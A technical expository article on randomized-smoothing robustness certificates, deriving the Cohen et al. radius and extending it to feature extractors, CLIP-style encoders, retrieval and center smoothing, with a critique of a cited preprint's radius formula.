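# The limits of randomized-smoothing certificates for feature extractors and high-dimensional inputs

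## What does Gaussian smoothing guarantee, and for which function?

Randomized smoothing makes a machine-learning model provably resistant to small changes in its input. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and takes the majority vote or the average of the outputs. As the input changes, the vote shares change gradually even where the model's own output jumps, and a theorem bounds how fast they can change. This bound gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the majority vote.

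Gaussian smoothing is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that lie very close to an ordinary input x but get a different answer from the model. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. The difference between the two inputs is the perturbation, written δ, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. On pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by about 80 each, a hundred by about 25 or a thousand by about 8. Across these four cases,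 the ℓ∞ norm falls from 255 levels to about 8.

Many defences against such perturbations have worked only until someone designed a better attack. A certificate can't be defeated this way because it is a proof, computed for a particular input, that no perturbation below a stated size changes the answer. It guarantees only that the answer is stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout a neighbourhood of x. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and certified accuracy at r, the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

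### The theorem

Let f be the base model, meaning the original network, and suppose for now that it returns a class. The smoothed model g returns the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise ε disturbs the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise is independent in each coordinate and has standard deviation σ, the noise scale, which is the same for every input. Write p_A for the probability of the most frequent class and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class at x + δ as at x for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is smaller than

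R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A, and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). This simpler form is also valid with more than two classes, since the runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A.

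The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any architecture and size or a random function. The formula also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, which matters because in practice both have to be estimated by sampling. Anderson and colleagues state the same result for a base model that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class, with g averaging the scores instead of counting votes. Lecuyer and colleagues and Li and colleagues had earlier proved guarantees for the same construction, but with smaller radii. With the larger radius, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at r = 0.5 on a sample of ImageNet, a dataset too large for the other certification methods of the time.

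If σ = 0.5 and f returns its most common class on 90% of the noisy copies, then R = 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If the remaining 10% of the votes are split so that the runner-up has only 5%, the longer formula gives 0.73. With the shorter formula, 99% agreement gives 1.16 and 99.9% gives 1.55, so the radius grows slowly, but it has no upper limit. It becomes infinite only at p_A = 1. This is reasonable because Gaussian noise can reach any point of the input space, so a model that returns one class with probability 1 returns it almost everywhere.

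### Why the worst base model is linear

The two-class proof assumes only that f returns class A with probability p_A when Gaussian noise is added to x. The goal is to show that this probability exceeds one half when the noise is added to x + δ instead. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider every base model consistent with p_A and look for the one least likely to return class A after the shift.

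Picture the region where f returns class A. It has to contain a share p_A of the Gaussian centred at x, and the worst case is the region that contains the smallest possible share of the Gaussian centred at x + δ. To build that region, one should fill it first with points that are common under the old Gaussian and rare under the new one. The ratio of the new density to the old at a point z works out as

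exp(δᵀz/σ² + constant),

and the only thing about z that enters it is how far z lies in the direction of δ. The cheapest points are therefore those furthest back along δ. Filling the region from that end until it holds a share p_A of the old Gaussian produces a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Any other region of the same mass can only do better under the shift: exchanging a piece of it that lies beyond the boundary for a piece of equal old mass on the near side would lower its share of the new Gaussian. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about the best way to decide which of two distributions a sample came from.

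The worst base model is thus a linear classifier, and its behaviour is easy to calculate. Under the old Gaussian the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations ahead of the centre. Moving the centre by δ brings it closer by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm, so the probability of class A becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This lower bound exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the two-class theorem. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the vote for class A from 90% to 75% at worst. At length 0.64 the worst case is a tie, and at 0.8 the vote for class A could fall to 37%.

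For more than two classes, the proof uses the half-space argument twice. One half-space gives the lowest possible probability for class A after the shift. A second, facing the opposite direction, gives the highest possible probability for the runner-up class, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = R.

The same construction shows that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f. For any perturbation δ longer than R, the linear classifier just described has the right p_A and p_B at x, but its smoothed version predicts a different class at x + δ. This works in every direction, so the perturbations that one can certify from p_A and p_B alone form exactly an ℓ2 ball. A particular network may well be stable further out, because real decision boundaries are not flat and cannot be perpendicular to every perturbation, but p_A and p_B are not enough to prove it.

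For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius does not depend on σ. Smoothing leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, because a Gaussian always puts more than half of its mass on the side of the boundary where its centre lies. If x lies at distance D from the boundary, the top-class probability p_A is Φ(D/σ), so the theorem gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = σ × D/σ = D, the true distance. Doubling σ halves Φ⁻¹(p_A), which leaves the radius the same. In general, a larger σ helps only to the extent that f still predicts the same class under the stronger noise, and how often networks do that is a question about accuracy.

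### The same result as a Lipschitz bound

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L per unit change in its input. The vote shares of a smoothed model can have a Lipschitz constant, although a classifier cannot in the strict sense, because its output jumps at every decision boundary. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this property of vote shares to give a shorter proof of the theorem. If P(x) is the probability that f returns a given class on a noisy copy of x, then Φ⁻¹(P(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ.

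This follows from a bound on how fast P can rise as x moves in a direction u. When σ = 1, the slope of P is the average, over the noise, of f's value times the noise component along u. Among functions with values between 0 and 1 and average p, this average is largest for the one that equals 1 where the component along u is greatest and 0 elsewhere, which is again the indicator of a half-space. Its slope is the height of the normal density at Φ⁻¹(p), which is also the slope of Φ at that point. After applying Φ⁻¹, the slope is therefore exactly 1 for the half-space and at most 1 for any other f. For general σ the bound is 1/σ.

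A perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's probability by at most the same amount. The gap between them starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), so it cannot close before ‖δ‖ reaches the certified radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Applying Φ⁻¹ before measuring the movement gives a larger certified radius. Salman and colleagues also prove a bound on P itself, with constant √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. With that constant, the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.25, and even a unanimous vote certifies no more than about 0.63σ. The constant is twice as large as necessary for a quantity between 0 and 1, because the half-space slope is never steeper than 1/(σ√(2π)), its value at p = 0.5. Halving it raises the radius in the example to 0.50. This is still below 0.64 because a single slope for all values of P has to allow for the steepest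 part of the curve, and the curve is flatter at a vote of 90%.

The Lipschitz form holds for any function with values between 0 and 1, whether or not those values are votes for a class. This makes it a natural starting point for models that do not classify.

### How far the noisy copies lie from the input

In high dimension, the noisy copies of x at which f is sampled typically lie outside the immediate neighbourhood that the certificate covers. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d independent terms, one for each input coordinate, each with mean σ². The sum is therefore close to σ²d, and the length is close to σ√d, with a spread of only about σ/√2 however large d becomes.

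For a CIFAR-10 image, which has d = 3,072, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has an average length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has d = 150,528, the average length is about 194. The noisy copies lie in a thin shell around x, at a distance about 43 times the example's certified radius of 0.64 in the first case and 300 times in the second, so almost none are near x.

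Such distant samples can support a statement about such small perturbations because the proof uses only a sample's position along δ. In any one direction the noise has standard deviation σ, which is of the same order as the certified radius. The noise vector's great length comes from its components in thousands of other directions, which are unrelated to the perturbation. Moving the centre by 0.64 shifts the shell slightly, and the old and new shells overlap heavily, so most noisy copies of x + δ could as well have been noisy copies of x. Cohen and colleagues describe the large random perturbations as drowning out the small adversarial one.

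The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f. Suppose f were changed to give a wrong answer at every point within distance 1 of a CIFAR-10 image x. At σ = 0.5, noise practically never lands that close to x, so p_A would not change measurably and the certified radius would still be 0.64. The certificate would remain true because g's predictions depend almost entirely on f's values on the shell where the noise lands, but f would be wrong at x and everywhere in the certified ball. Because noisy copies lie so far from the original images, a network trained only on clean images may also classify them poorly, and Cohen and colleagues trained their base models on noisy images.

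The guarantee also doesn't carry over to every way of counting the votes. A system might discard noisy copies on which f is unsure and take the majority of the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting the leading class's share of the remaining votes into the formula can certify a ball with a decision boundary inside it. The proof controls the probability of a fixed event over all noisy copies, but a share of the kept copies is a ratio whose denominator, the probability that a copy is kept, also changes as the input moves. The paper's simplest counterexample has one input coordinate, σ = 1, and a filter that keeps only the copies on which f is more than 90% confident, which are those above 1 or below −1. At the point −0.1, the leading class has 57.6% of the kept votes and the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but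 the predicted class changes at 0, a distance of 0.1.

The remedy is to calculate each class's probability as a share of all the noisy copies, including those the filter discards. If a filter discards nine copies in ten and class A wins nine tenths of the rest, class A has a probability of 0.09, not 0.9. With two classes, the other has 0.01, and the formula at σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.25, compared with 0.64 if only the retained copies are counted. The filtered model's decisions don't change, because dividing both counts by the same number leaves the larger one larger. Khilji and colleagues prove that the share of retained copies is also safe to use when those copies form a convex region.

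### Models that return a vector

Many networks return a list of numbers, called a feature vector or embedding, rather than a class. These feature extractors map similar inputs to nearby vectors, and a separate component then makes the decision. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) studies a common arrangement for classes that the network never saw in training and that have only a few examples each. The feature vectors of each class's examples are averaged into a prototype, and a new input gets the class of the nearest prototype. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) deals with image retrieval, where there are no classes and the answer is the stored image whose feature vector is closest to the query's.

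Feature extractors are worth protecting in their own right because many systems share them. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) considers image encoders such as CLIP, which turn pictures into vectors. A language model or another decoder then uses these vectors for captioning, answering questions or classification. Successful attacks on such systems typically distort the feature vector heavily. Xia and colleagues cite attacks that steer features towards a chosen target and succeed more than 90% of the time in image captioning against commercial models.

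The theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not apply directly to feature extractors. It uses p_A and p_B, the probabilities of the two most likely classes from a fixed list when noise is added to the input. A feature extractor's output varies continuously, so noisy copies of an input may all give different vectors, and there is no most frequent output whose probability could be measured. The natural smoothed model is the average of the feature vectors over the noise, and a certificate for it has to bound how far that average moves in feature space when the input is perturbed.

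The theorem applies unchanged if we treat the extractor and the nearest-prototype rule as a single classifier, so that each noisy copy of the input votes for the class of its nearest prototype. But the certificate covers only that vote with those prototypes. Adding a class means certifying again, and the certificate doesn't extend to a retrieval system or caption generator that uses the same feature vectors. The vote is also a different function from the averaged feature vector, and the two can pick different classes for the same input.

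The choice of what to certify for the averaged vector is therefore still open. Pautov and colleagues bound how far it can move, and they state their theorem for a deterministic extractor, feature vectors of length one and a continuously differentiable average. The classification theorem allows f to be random and does not require it to be smooth, so it is unclear whether the first and last of these conditions restrict anything in practice. A system that runs its extractor once, without noise, uses f, and the rewired network above gives reason to doubt that a certificate for g covers it. Even for g, we cannot compute the average over the noise exactly and can only estimate it from a finite sample with finite-precision arithmetic. The formula for R multiplies by σ, but noise also destroys the content that f needs to recognise anything. The formula does not include the input dimension d, although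 as d increases, the length of the noise grows with √d and an attacker has more coordinates to change.

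## What can be certified when the output is a feature vector?

For a feature extractor, the smoothed model g returns the average feature vector over noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Pautov and colleagues bound how far this average can move when the input changes. They assume that every feature vector has length one, which a network can ensure by dividing each vector by its own length. Their theorem is that

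‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖, with L = √(2/(πσ²)), or about 0.80/σ.

At σ = 0.5, for example, a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the averaged feature vector by at most 0.16. Salman and colleagues had proved the same constant for a single vote share. The result is less obvious for a vector with hundreds of entries, since small changes in each entry could add up.

### Why the dimensions drop out of the bound

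Write the average as an integral over the noisy inputs y = x + ε. The input x then appears only in the Gaussian density centred on it, so we can differentiate g without differentiating f. If x moves in a direction v of length one, the density at y changes at a rate of (y − x)·v/σ² times its current value. The rate of change of g in the direction v is therefore

(1/σ²) E[f(x + ε)(ε·v)],

a vector with one entry per feature. If its length never exceeds L, at any input and in any direction, then g has Lipschitz constant L, because we can travel from x to x + δ in a straight line and add up the movement along the way.

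The length of an average is at most the average of the lengths. Since f(x + ε) always has length one, the rate of change has length at most E|ε·v|/σ².

Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation in every coordinate has the same distribution after any rotation. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first axis points along v, we see that ε·v is distributed like a single coordinate of the noise, however many coordinates there are. The mean absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation σ is σ√(2/π), and dividing this by σ² gives L.

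A cruder proof would replace |ε·v| with the full length of the noise, which is about σ√d. As Pautov and colleagues point out, the constant would then depend on the dimension. It would be about 55/σ for a CIFAR-10 image and 388/σ for a 224 by 224 colour image, nearly 500 times too large in the second case. The constant does not depend on the number of features because the proof treats f(x + ε) as one vector of length one. If we knew only that each feature lies between −1 and 1 and bounded each one separately, the constant would grow with the square root of the number of features, a factor of about 23 for the 512 features in the paper's experiments.

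After the change of variables, the printed proof leaves the rotation matrix inside the integral where its determinant should be. This error doesn't affect the constant, because both have size 1.

No smaller constant would work for all extractors with unit-length outputs. Suppose f returns a vector c on one side of a flat boundary and −c on the other. The average is zero on the boundary, and a small step s away from it changes the average by 0.80s/σ. In the previous section, this constant was twice as large as necessary for a quantity between 0 and 1. Here the factor of two is needed because the output can change from c to −c, a distance of 2.

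The proof requires only that feature vectors have length at most 1. If the limit is B instead, the constant becomes 0.80B/σ. Some limit is necessary, because multiplying every feature by ten makes g change ten times as fast.

### From a moving feature vector to a certified radius

A bound on movement becomes a certificate once we know how far g(x) can move before the decision changes. In nearest-prototype classification, let c₁ be the prototype closest to g(x) and c₂ the next closest. The points equally far from both form a flat boundary, which lies halfway between them and at right angles to the line joining them. The shortest way to the boundary is therefore parallel to c₂ − c₁. Let w be the vector of length one in that direction. After a move of length γ along w, the two distances have to be equal:

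‖g(x) + γw − c₁‖² = ‖g(x) + γw − c₂‖².

Expanding both sides and cancelling γ² leaves

2γ w·(c₂ − c₁) = ‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖².

Since w points along c₂ − c₁, the product w·(c₂ − c₁) is just ‖c₂ − c₁‖, and

γ = (‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖).

The input must move by at least γ/L to move the averaged feature vector by γ, so the certified radius is R = γ/L = γσ√(π/2), or about 1.25γσ.

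The preprint by Pautov and colleagues has ‖c₂ − c₁‖² in the denominator instead of ‖c₂ − c₁‖ in the theorem, the last line of its proof and the pseudocode for the certification procedure. The step just before that last line gives the first power, as above. The square also can't be right because multiplying every feature by ten should make a distance in feature space ten times larger, but it doesn't change a ratio of squared lengths.

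The difference can be large. Suppose two prototypes of length one are 30° apart and g(x) = 0.8c₁. The prototypes are 0.518 apart, so γ is 0.207 and the certified radius is 0.26σ. The printed formula gives 0.40 for γ and 0.50σ for the radius. With the same g(x) and unit-length prototypes, it gives 0.50σ at any angle. The correct radius is only 0.09σ at 10°, but it is 0.71σ at 90°, where the printed formula understates it. The two formulas agree at 60°, where the prototypes are exactly 1 apart.

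A small example shows that the printed radius can be too large. Let f return a single feature, equal to +1 on one side of a flat boundary and −1 on the other. Each class has five examples. Three of class A's examples give +1 and two give −1, so its prototype is 0.2. Class B has the reverse, so its prototype is −0.2. Suppose x lies on the positive side, 0.253σ from the boundary. Then 60% of its noisy copies give +1, so g(x) = 0.2 and the prediction is A. The prediction changes to B when the input crosses the boundary. The correct formula certifies a radius of 0.251σ, just under the true distance, while the printed one certifies 0.63σ.

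Using only the two nearest prototypes can also make the certificate too large. The closest boundary does not always belong to the second-closest prototype, because the distance to a boundary depends on how far apart the two prototypes are as well as on how far each is from g(x). Suppose there is one feature, the prototypes are 0.4, 0.6 and −0.6, and g(x) = 0.1. The two nearest prototypes are 0.4 and 0.6, and the boundary between them is at 0.5, a distance of 0.4 from g(x). But the boundary between 0.4 and −0.6 is at −0.1, a distance of 0.2, so the certificate would be twice as large as it should be. Calculating γ against every rival prototype and using the smallest value avoids this error.

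Neither problem affects the Lipschitz theorem, but both affect how far to trust the paper's certified accuracies. Those accuracies come from a small convolutional network tested at a default noise scale of 1.0 on 500 images from each of three datasets: a collection of bird species and few-shot versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-100. If the code follows the pseudocode, it overstates the radius wherever the two nearest prototypes are less than 1 apart. The paper's attacks on the smoothed model can't show whether the radius is overstated. Pautov and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step attack is not the best test, and their 20-step attack was stronger.

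### A ceiling at 1.25σ

Even with the right formula, the radius R has an upper limit, unlike the radius in Cohen and colleagues' classification theorem. If the prototypes all have length 1, every boundary between two of them passes through the origin. The averaged vector g(x) has length at most 1, so it is at most 1 away from the boundary, and R can't exceed √(π/2)σ, or about 1.25σ.

This applies directly to one-shot learning, where each class has a single example and its prototype is that example's feature vector. Most inputs will have a radius well below the ceiling. If every noisy copy has the feature vector c₁, then γ is the sine of half the angle between the prototypes. The radius is 1.25σ when the prototypes point in opposite directions, 0.89σ when they are at right angles and 0.32σ when they are 30° apart. In practice the noisy copies' feature vectors differ, so their average is shorter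 and closer to the boundary. With several examples per class, the prototypes are averages too and may differ in length. The boundary then need not pass through the origin, and the ceiling rises. It never exceeds 2.5σ, because two points in a ball of radius one are at most 2 apart.

The ceiling comes from using one slope for all positions of g(x). Applying Φ⁻¹ first removes it, as it did for vote shares. Let u be the vector of length one that points from c₂ towards c₁. The quantity (1 + u·f)/2 is always between 0 and 1, so the result of Salman and colleagues applies to its average. For prototypes of equal length, u·g(x) is exactly γ and the decision changes when it reaches zero, which gives

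R = σΦ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2).

In the 30° example, the certified radius is still 0.26σ because the curve is almost straight near its middle. At γ = 0.9, the radius is 1.64σ, compared with 1.13σ from the Lipschitz constant. The gain therefore matters only when the prototypes are far apart and the input's noisy copies mostly agree.

### Certifying the direction of the feature vector

Xia and colleagues' method, Feature-Space Smoothing, certifies the feature vector itself rather than a decision based on it. They measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

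The certificate starts from what they call the Gaussian robustness score. Add noise to x many times, take the cosine between each noisy copy's feature vector and the clean feature vector f(x), and average. The score rescales this average to lie between 0 and 1:

Ŝ(x) = (1 + average cosine)/2.

The theorem is that, for any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖/σ < Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)),

cos(g(x + δ), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ) − 1.

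The proof uses the technique from the end of the previous subsection, with f(x) as the fixed direction. For any input z, the quantity (1 + f(z)·f(x))/2 lies between 0 and 1. Its average over the noise around x is Ŝ(x), and Φ⁻¹ of that average can fall by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ. This gives a lower bound on the product g(x + δ)·f(x). To turn the product into a cosine, we divide by the length of g(x + δ), which is at most one. The condition on δ ensures that the product is positive, so the division can't make it smaller and the lower bound still holds.

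Xia and colleagues use a cosine of 0.5 as their standard for a protected feature vector. Setting the bound equal to 0.5 gives the radius

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)),

where Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.67. The radius is positive only if the noisy copies have an average cosine above 0.5 with the clean vector. For an average of 0.8, Ŝ is 0.9 and the radius is 0.61σ. The Lipschitz constant alone would give (0.8 − 0.5)/0.80, or about 0.38σ.

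The experiments use the encoders CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, which map images and captions into a common feature space where an image lies close to its own caption. None of them works well on noisy images, so Xia and colleagues add two small networks and leave the encoder unchanged. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans each noisy image before it reaches the encoder, and a mapper then adjusts the feature vector. The smoothed model averages the mapper's output over the noise, and the certificate compares this average with the original encoder's feature vector for the clean image. The proof still holds as long as the mapper's output is again scaled to a length of at most one.

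They trained the two networks on 5,000 ImageNet images from 50 classes and measured the certificates on 2,500 other images from the same classes, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The last two columns of the table give the share of images whose cosine provably stays above 0.5 under any perturbation of length 0.25, which is enough to change one colour value of one pixel by 64 brightness levels.

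| Encoder | σ | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius, with added networks | Certified at 0.25, encoder alone | Certified at 0.25, with added networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.25 | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.1% | 63.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 2.0% | 81.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.25 | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.0% | 53.4% |
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.101 | 0.455 | 2.6% | 94.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.50 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 5.6% | 98.1% |
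| EVA-CLIP | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.363 | 0.1% | 74.0% |

Smoothing gives the unmodified encoders very small average certified radii, and doubling the noise scale makes the radii slightly smaller for CLIP and EVA-CLIP. Adding the networks raises the average radius at σ = 0.5 to between 0.36 and 0.51. For SigLIP 2, this corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.91 between noisy and clean features. The training and test images came from the same 50 classes, so the averages may be lower on other kinds of images, though each individual certificate would still be valid.

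Direct attacks suggest that the certificates are conservative. Xia and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the encoder and both added networks to search for perturbations that lower the cosine. With CLIP at σ = 0.5, their stronger attack left the cosine above 0.5 for 98.0% of images at a perturbation length of 2 and for 58.2% at a length of 4. The certificate covers only 0.8% of images at a length of 0.75. This gap may exist partly because the attack is weaker than it could be and partly because the proof is loose, and the experiment can't separate the two.

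### Why a cosine of 0.5 may not preserve the answer

A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60°, but many decisions change after a feature vector has turned much less than that. Suppose a system retrieves the caption whose vector has the highest cosine with an image's feature vector. The best caption scores 0.30, the runner-up scores 0.25, and the two caption vectors have a cosine of 0.8 with each other.

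The answer changes when the image vector scores equally on both captions. The vectors that do so are at right angles to the difference between the two caption vectors. The closest of them to the clean vector is its projection onto that set, scaled back to length one, and Xia and colleagues show that the cosine between the two is

√(1 − (a₁ − a₂)²/(2(1 − ρ))),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two scores and ρ is the cosine between the captions. Here this is √(1 − 0.0025/0.4), or about 0.997. The boundary is only 4.5° away. A certificate that the cosine stays above 0.5 is true of this image and useless for deciding which caption it retrieves.

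The similarity to the correct caption can also fall, for example from 0.30 to −0.68 if the image vector turns by 60° directly away from the caption vector.

To certify a retrieval result, Xia and colleagues compute this threshold for every rival caption and use the largest in the radius formula in place of 0.5. In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.75) becomes Φ⁻¹(0.998), which is about 2.95. The radius is then positive only if the average cosine between the noisy copies and the clean vector is above 0.997. SigLIP 2's average is typically 0.91, so the result can't be certified.

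The bound from Pautov and colleagues certifies a small radius on this example, where the cosine bound certifies none. Suppose that the noisy features scatter evenly around the clean one, so that g(x) points in the same direction as f(x) but has length 0.91, and that the two captions are prototypes of length one. The caption vectors are 0.632 apart, so γ is 0.91 × 0.05/0.632, or 0.072, and the certified radius is 0.09σ. The cosine bound fails here because it uses only the average cosine, which falls when the noisy features scatter, even if their average hasn't turned. It also has to cover a turn in any direction, and most directions don't lead towards the rival caption.

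### Results for classification and retrieval

For ImageNet classification, Xia and colleagues trained a small classification layer on top of each encoder and certified its output at σ = 0.5. With CLIP and the added networks, certified accuracy was 79.0% at a radius of 0.25, 72.6% at 0.5 and 50.0% at 1.0. Ordinary randomized smoothing, with a majority vote over the same noisy images, gave 79.0%, 73.3% and 53.0%. With CLIP, the average radius was 0.82 for their method and 0.83 for ordinary smoothing, compared with 1.14 and 1.23 with SigLIP 2, and 0.91 and 0.83 with EVA-CLIP. These results depend heavily on the added networks. With CLIP alone, the average radius was 0.34. The mapper raised it to 0.62 and the denoiser to 0.73.

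These radii are much larger than the ones for the feature vectors themselves. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the weaker requirement, since a feature vector can turn a long way without crossing a class boundary, but that can't be the whole explanation. At σ = 0.5, a classification radius of 1.0 requires Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) to be at least 2, even with the most favourable boundary the formula allows. The same score would give a radius of at least 0.66 for a cosine of 0.5. With CLIP, 50.0% of the images reached a classification radius of 1.0, but only 9.2% reached a radius of even 0.625 for a cosine of 0.5.

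The two results must therefore come from different vectors. This fits the paper's description of the classifier, in which the classification layer converts the encoder's features into a prediction vector and compares it with one prototype per class. A prediction vector can change far less under noise than the features it comes from. If this reading is right, the strong classification results, like certificates for a majority vote, apply only to the encoder combined with that layer.

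Retrieval is a better test of the shared feature vector because it uses the encoder's features without a trained layer. On the 5,000 test images of MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, SigLIP 2 ranked a correct caption first for 67.7% of clean images without smoothing noise. At σ = 0.25, its certified accuracy was 60.1% at a radius of zero, 27.3% at 0.125 and 16.0% at 0.5. CLIP's figures at the same radii were 45.2%, 19.6% and 9.3%. When a correct caption had to stay among the first five rather than rank first, SigLIP 2's certified accuracy at 0.125 rose only to 29.8%.

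Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to having many captions with similar meanings, which leaves narrow margins like the one in the example. CLIP certified 16.8% of images at a radius of 0.25 when σ was 0.125. With the example's margin, certifying an image at that radius would require an average cosine above 0.999999 between its noisy and clean features, so the few images with large certificates must be very different from the example.

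For models that write text, there is no formula for the boundary between one answer and another, so Xia and colleagues tested these models by attacking them. They smoothed the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a language model that answers questions about pictures, using eight noisy copies of each image. On a ten-class image task, their strongest attack reduced the original model's accuracy from 92.4% to 3.8%, while the smoothed model was still 87.2% accurate under attack. Averaging over noise alone, without the added networks, gave 70.4%.

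The certificates cover changes far too small to explain this success. The attacks could change every colour value by up to 16 of 255 levels, an ℓ2 norm of up to about 24 on a 224 by 224 colour image, while the certified radii for CLIP at the same noise scale average 0.27. When Xia and colleagues doubled the permitted change, the smoothed model's accuracy fell to 35.2%.

### When the outputs cannot be averaged

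All of these certificates rely on an average and on straight-line geometry in feature space, but some outputs have neither. For instance, the overlap between two outlines of a tumour on a scan measures how similar they are, but their average may not be a sensible outline. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) handles such cases because it requires only a distance between outputs.

The smoothed model runs f on many noisy copies of x and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. Like a median, and unlike an average, this centre changes little when a minority of the outputs are extreme.

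The certificate for perturbations of size up to r uses a radius ρ chosen so that, for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r, the ball of radius ρ around the centre for x contains more than half of the outputs when noise is added to x + δ. The smallest ball containing at least half of those outputs therefore has radius at most ρ. The two balls must overlap because their probabilities sum to more than 1. Their centres, which are the smoothed outputs for x and x + δ, are therefore at most 2ρ apart.

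Testing whether an output of f falls inside a fixed ball gives a two-class classifier, so we can find ρ with the half-space argument from the previous section. If the ball contains a share p of the outputs at x, it contains at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the outputs after a perturbation of length r. This is more than half when p > Φ(r/σ). The ball must therefore contain more than 69% of the outputs at x for a perturbation of length 0.5σ, more than 84% for σ, and more than 98% for 2σ.

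Center smoothing gives a tighter bound when the outputs cluster more closely. If slightly more than 84% of an extractor's noisy feature vectors lie within 0.1 of the centre, a perturbation of length σ can move the center-smoothed output by at most 0.2, while the Lipschitz bound for the averaged vector is 0.80. If the same share lies within 0.6, the center smoothing bound is 1.2, so averaging gives the tighter bound.

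*Center Smoothing* has a disadvantage for very small perturbations because its bound, 2ρ, does not shrink to zero with r, as the bound for an average does. It shrinks only to twice the radius of the ball that contains half of the outputs. This reflects the fact that the centre can jump. If 51% of the noisy outputs are near one point and 49% are near another, a slight change of the input can reverse the majority and move the centre from one point to the other.

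Nearest-prototype classification is also harder to certify in a general metric space, because there is no flat boundary and the proof can use only the triangle inequality. If the centre is at distance a from the nearest prototype and b from the next, moving it by up to 2ρ can increase the first distance by 2ρ and decrease the second by the same amount. The prediction therefore cannot change when b − a > 4ρ. An input near the boundary may get no certificate, even for an arbitrarily small perturbation, whereas the averaged feature vector gets a positive radius at every point off the boundary.

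## Does the feature extractor have to be deterministic or differentiable?

The Lipschitz theorem of Pautov and colleagues assumes a deterministic extractor f, feature vectors of length one and a continuously differentiable average g, but only the limit on length restricts the choice of extractor. The proof also works for a random extractor if its randomness depends only on the noisy input. Gaussian noise makes g differentiable whatever f is.

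### Replacing a random extractor by its average

Some networks return different outputs when they run twice on the same input. With dropout, for example, a network switches off a random set of its units on each run. We can write such an extractor as f(z, w), where z is the noisy input and w stands for the network's internal random choices. Averaging over w with z held fixed gives a deterministic extractor,

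f̄(z) = E[f(z, w)].

If w is independent of the smoothing noise ε, it makes no difference whether we average over both at once or over w first:

g(x) = E[f(x + ε, w)] = E[f̄(x + ε)].

The random extractor f and the deterministic extractor f̄ therefore have the same smoothed model. The average of different unit vectors has length less than one, but the proof only requires a length of at most one, so the Lipschitz constant is still 0.80/σ.

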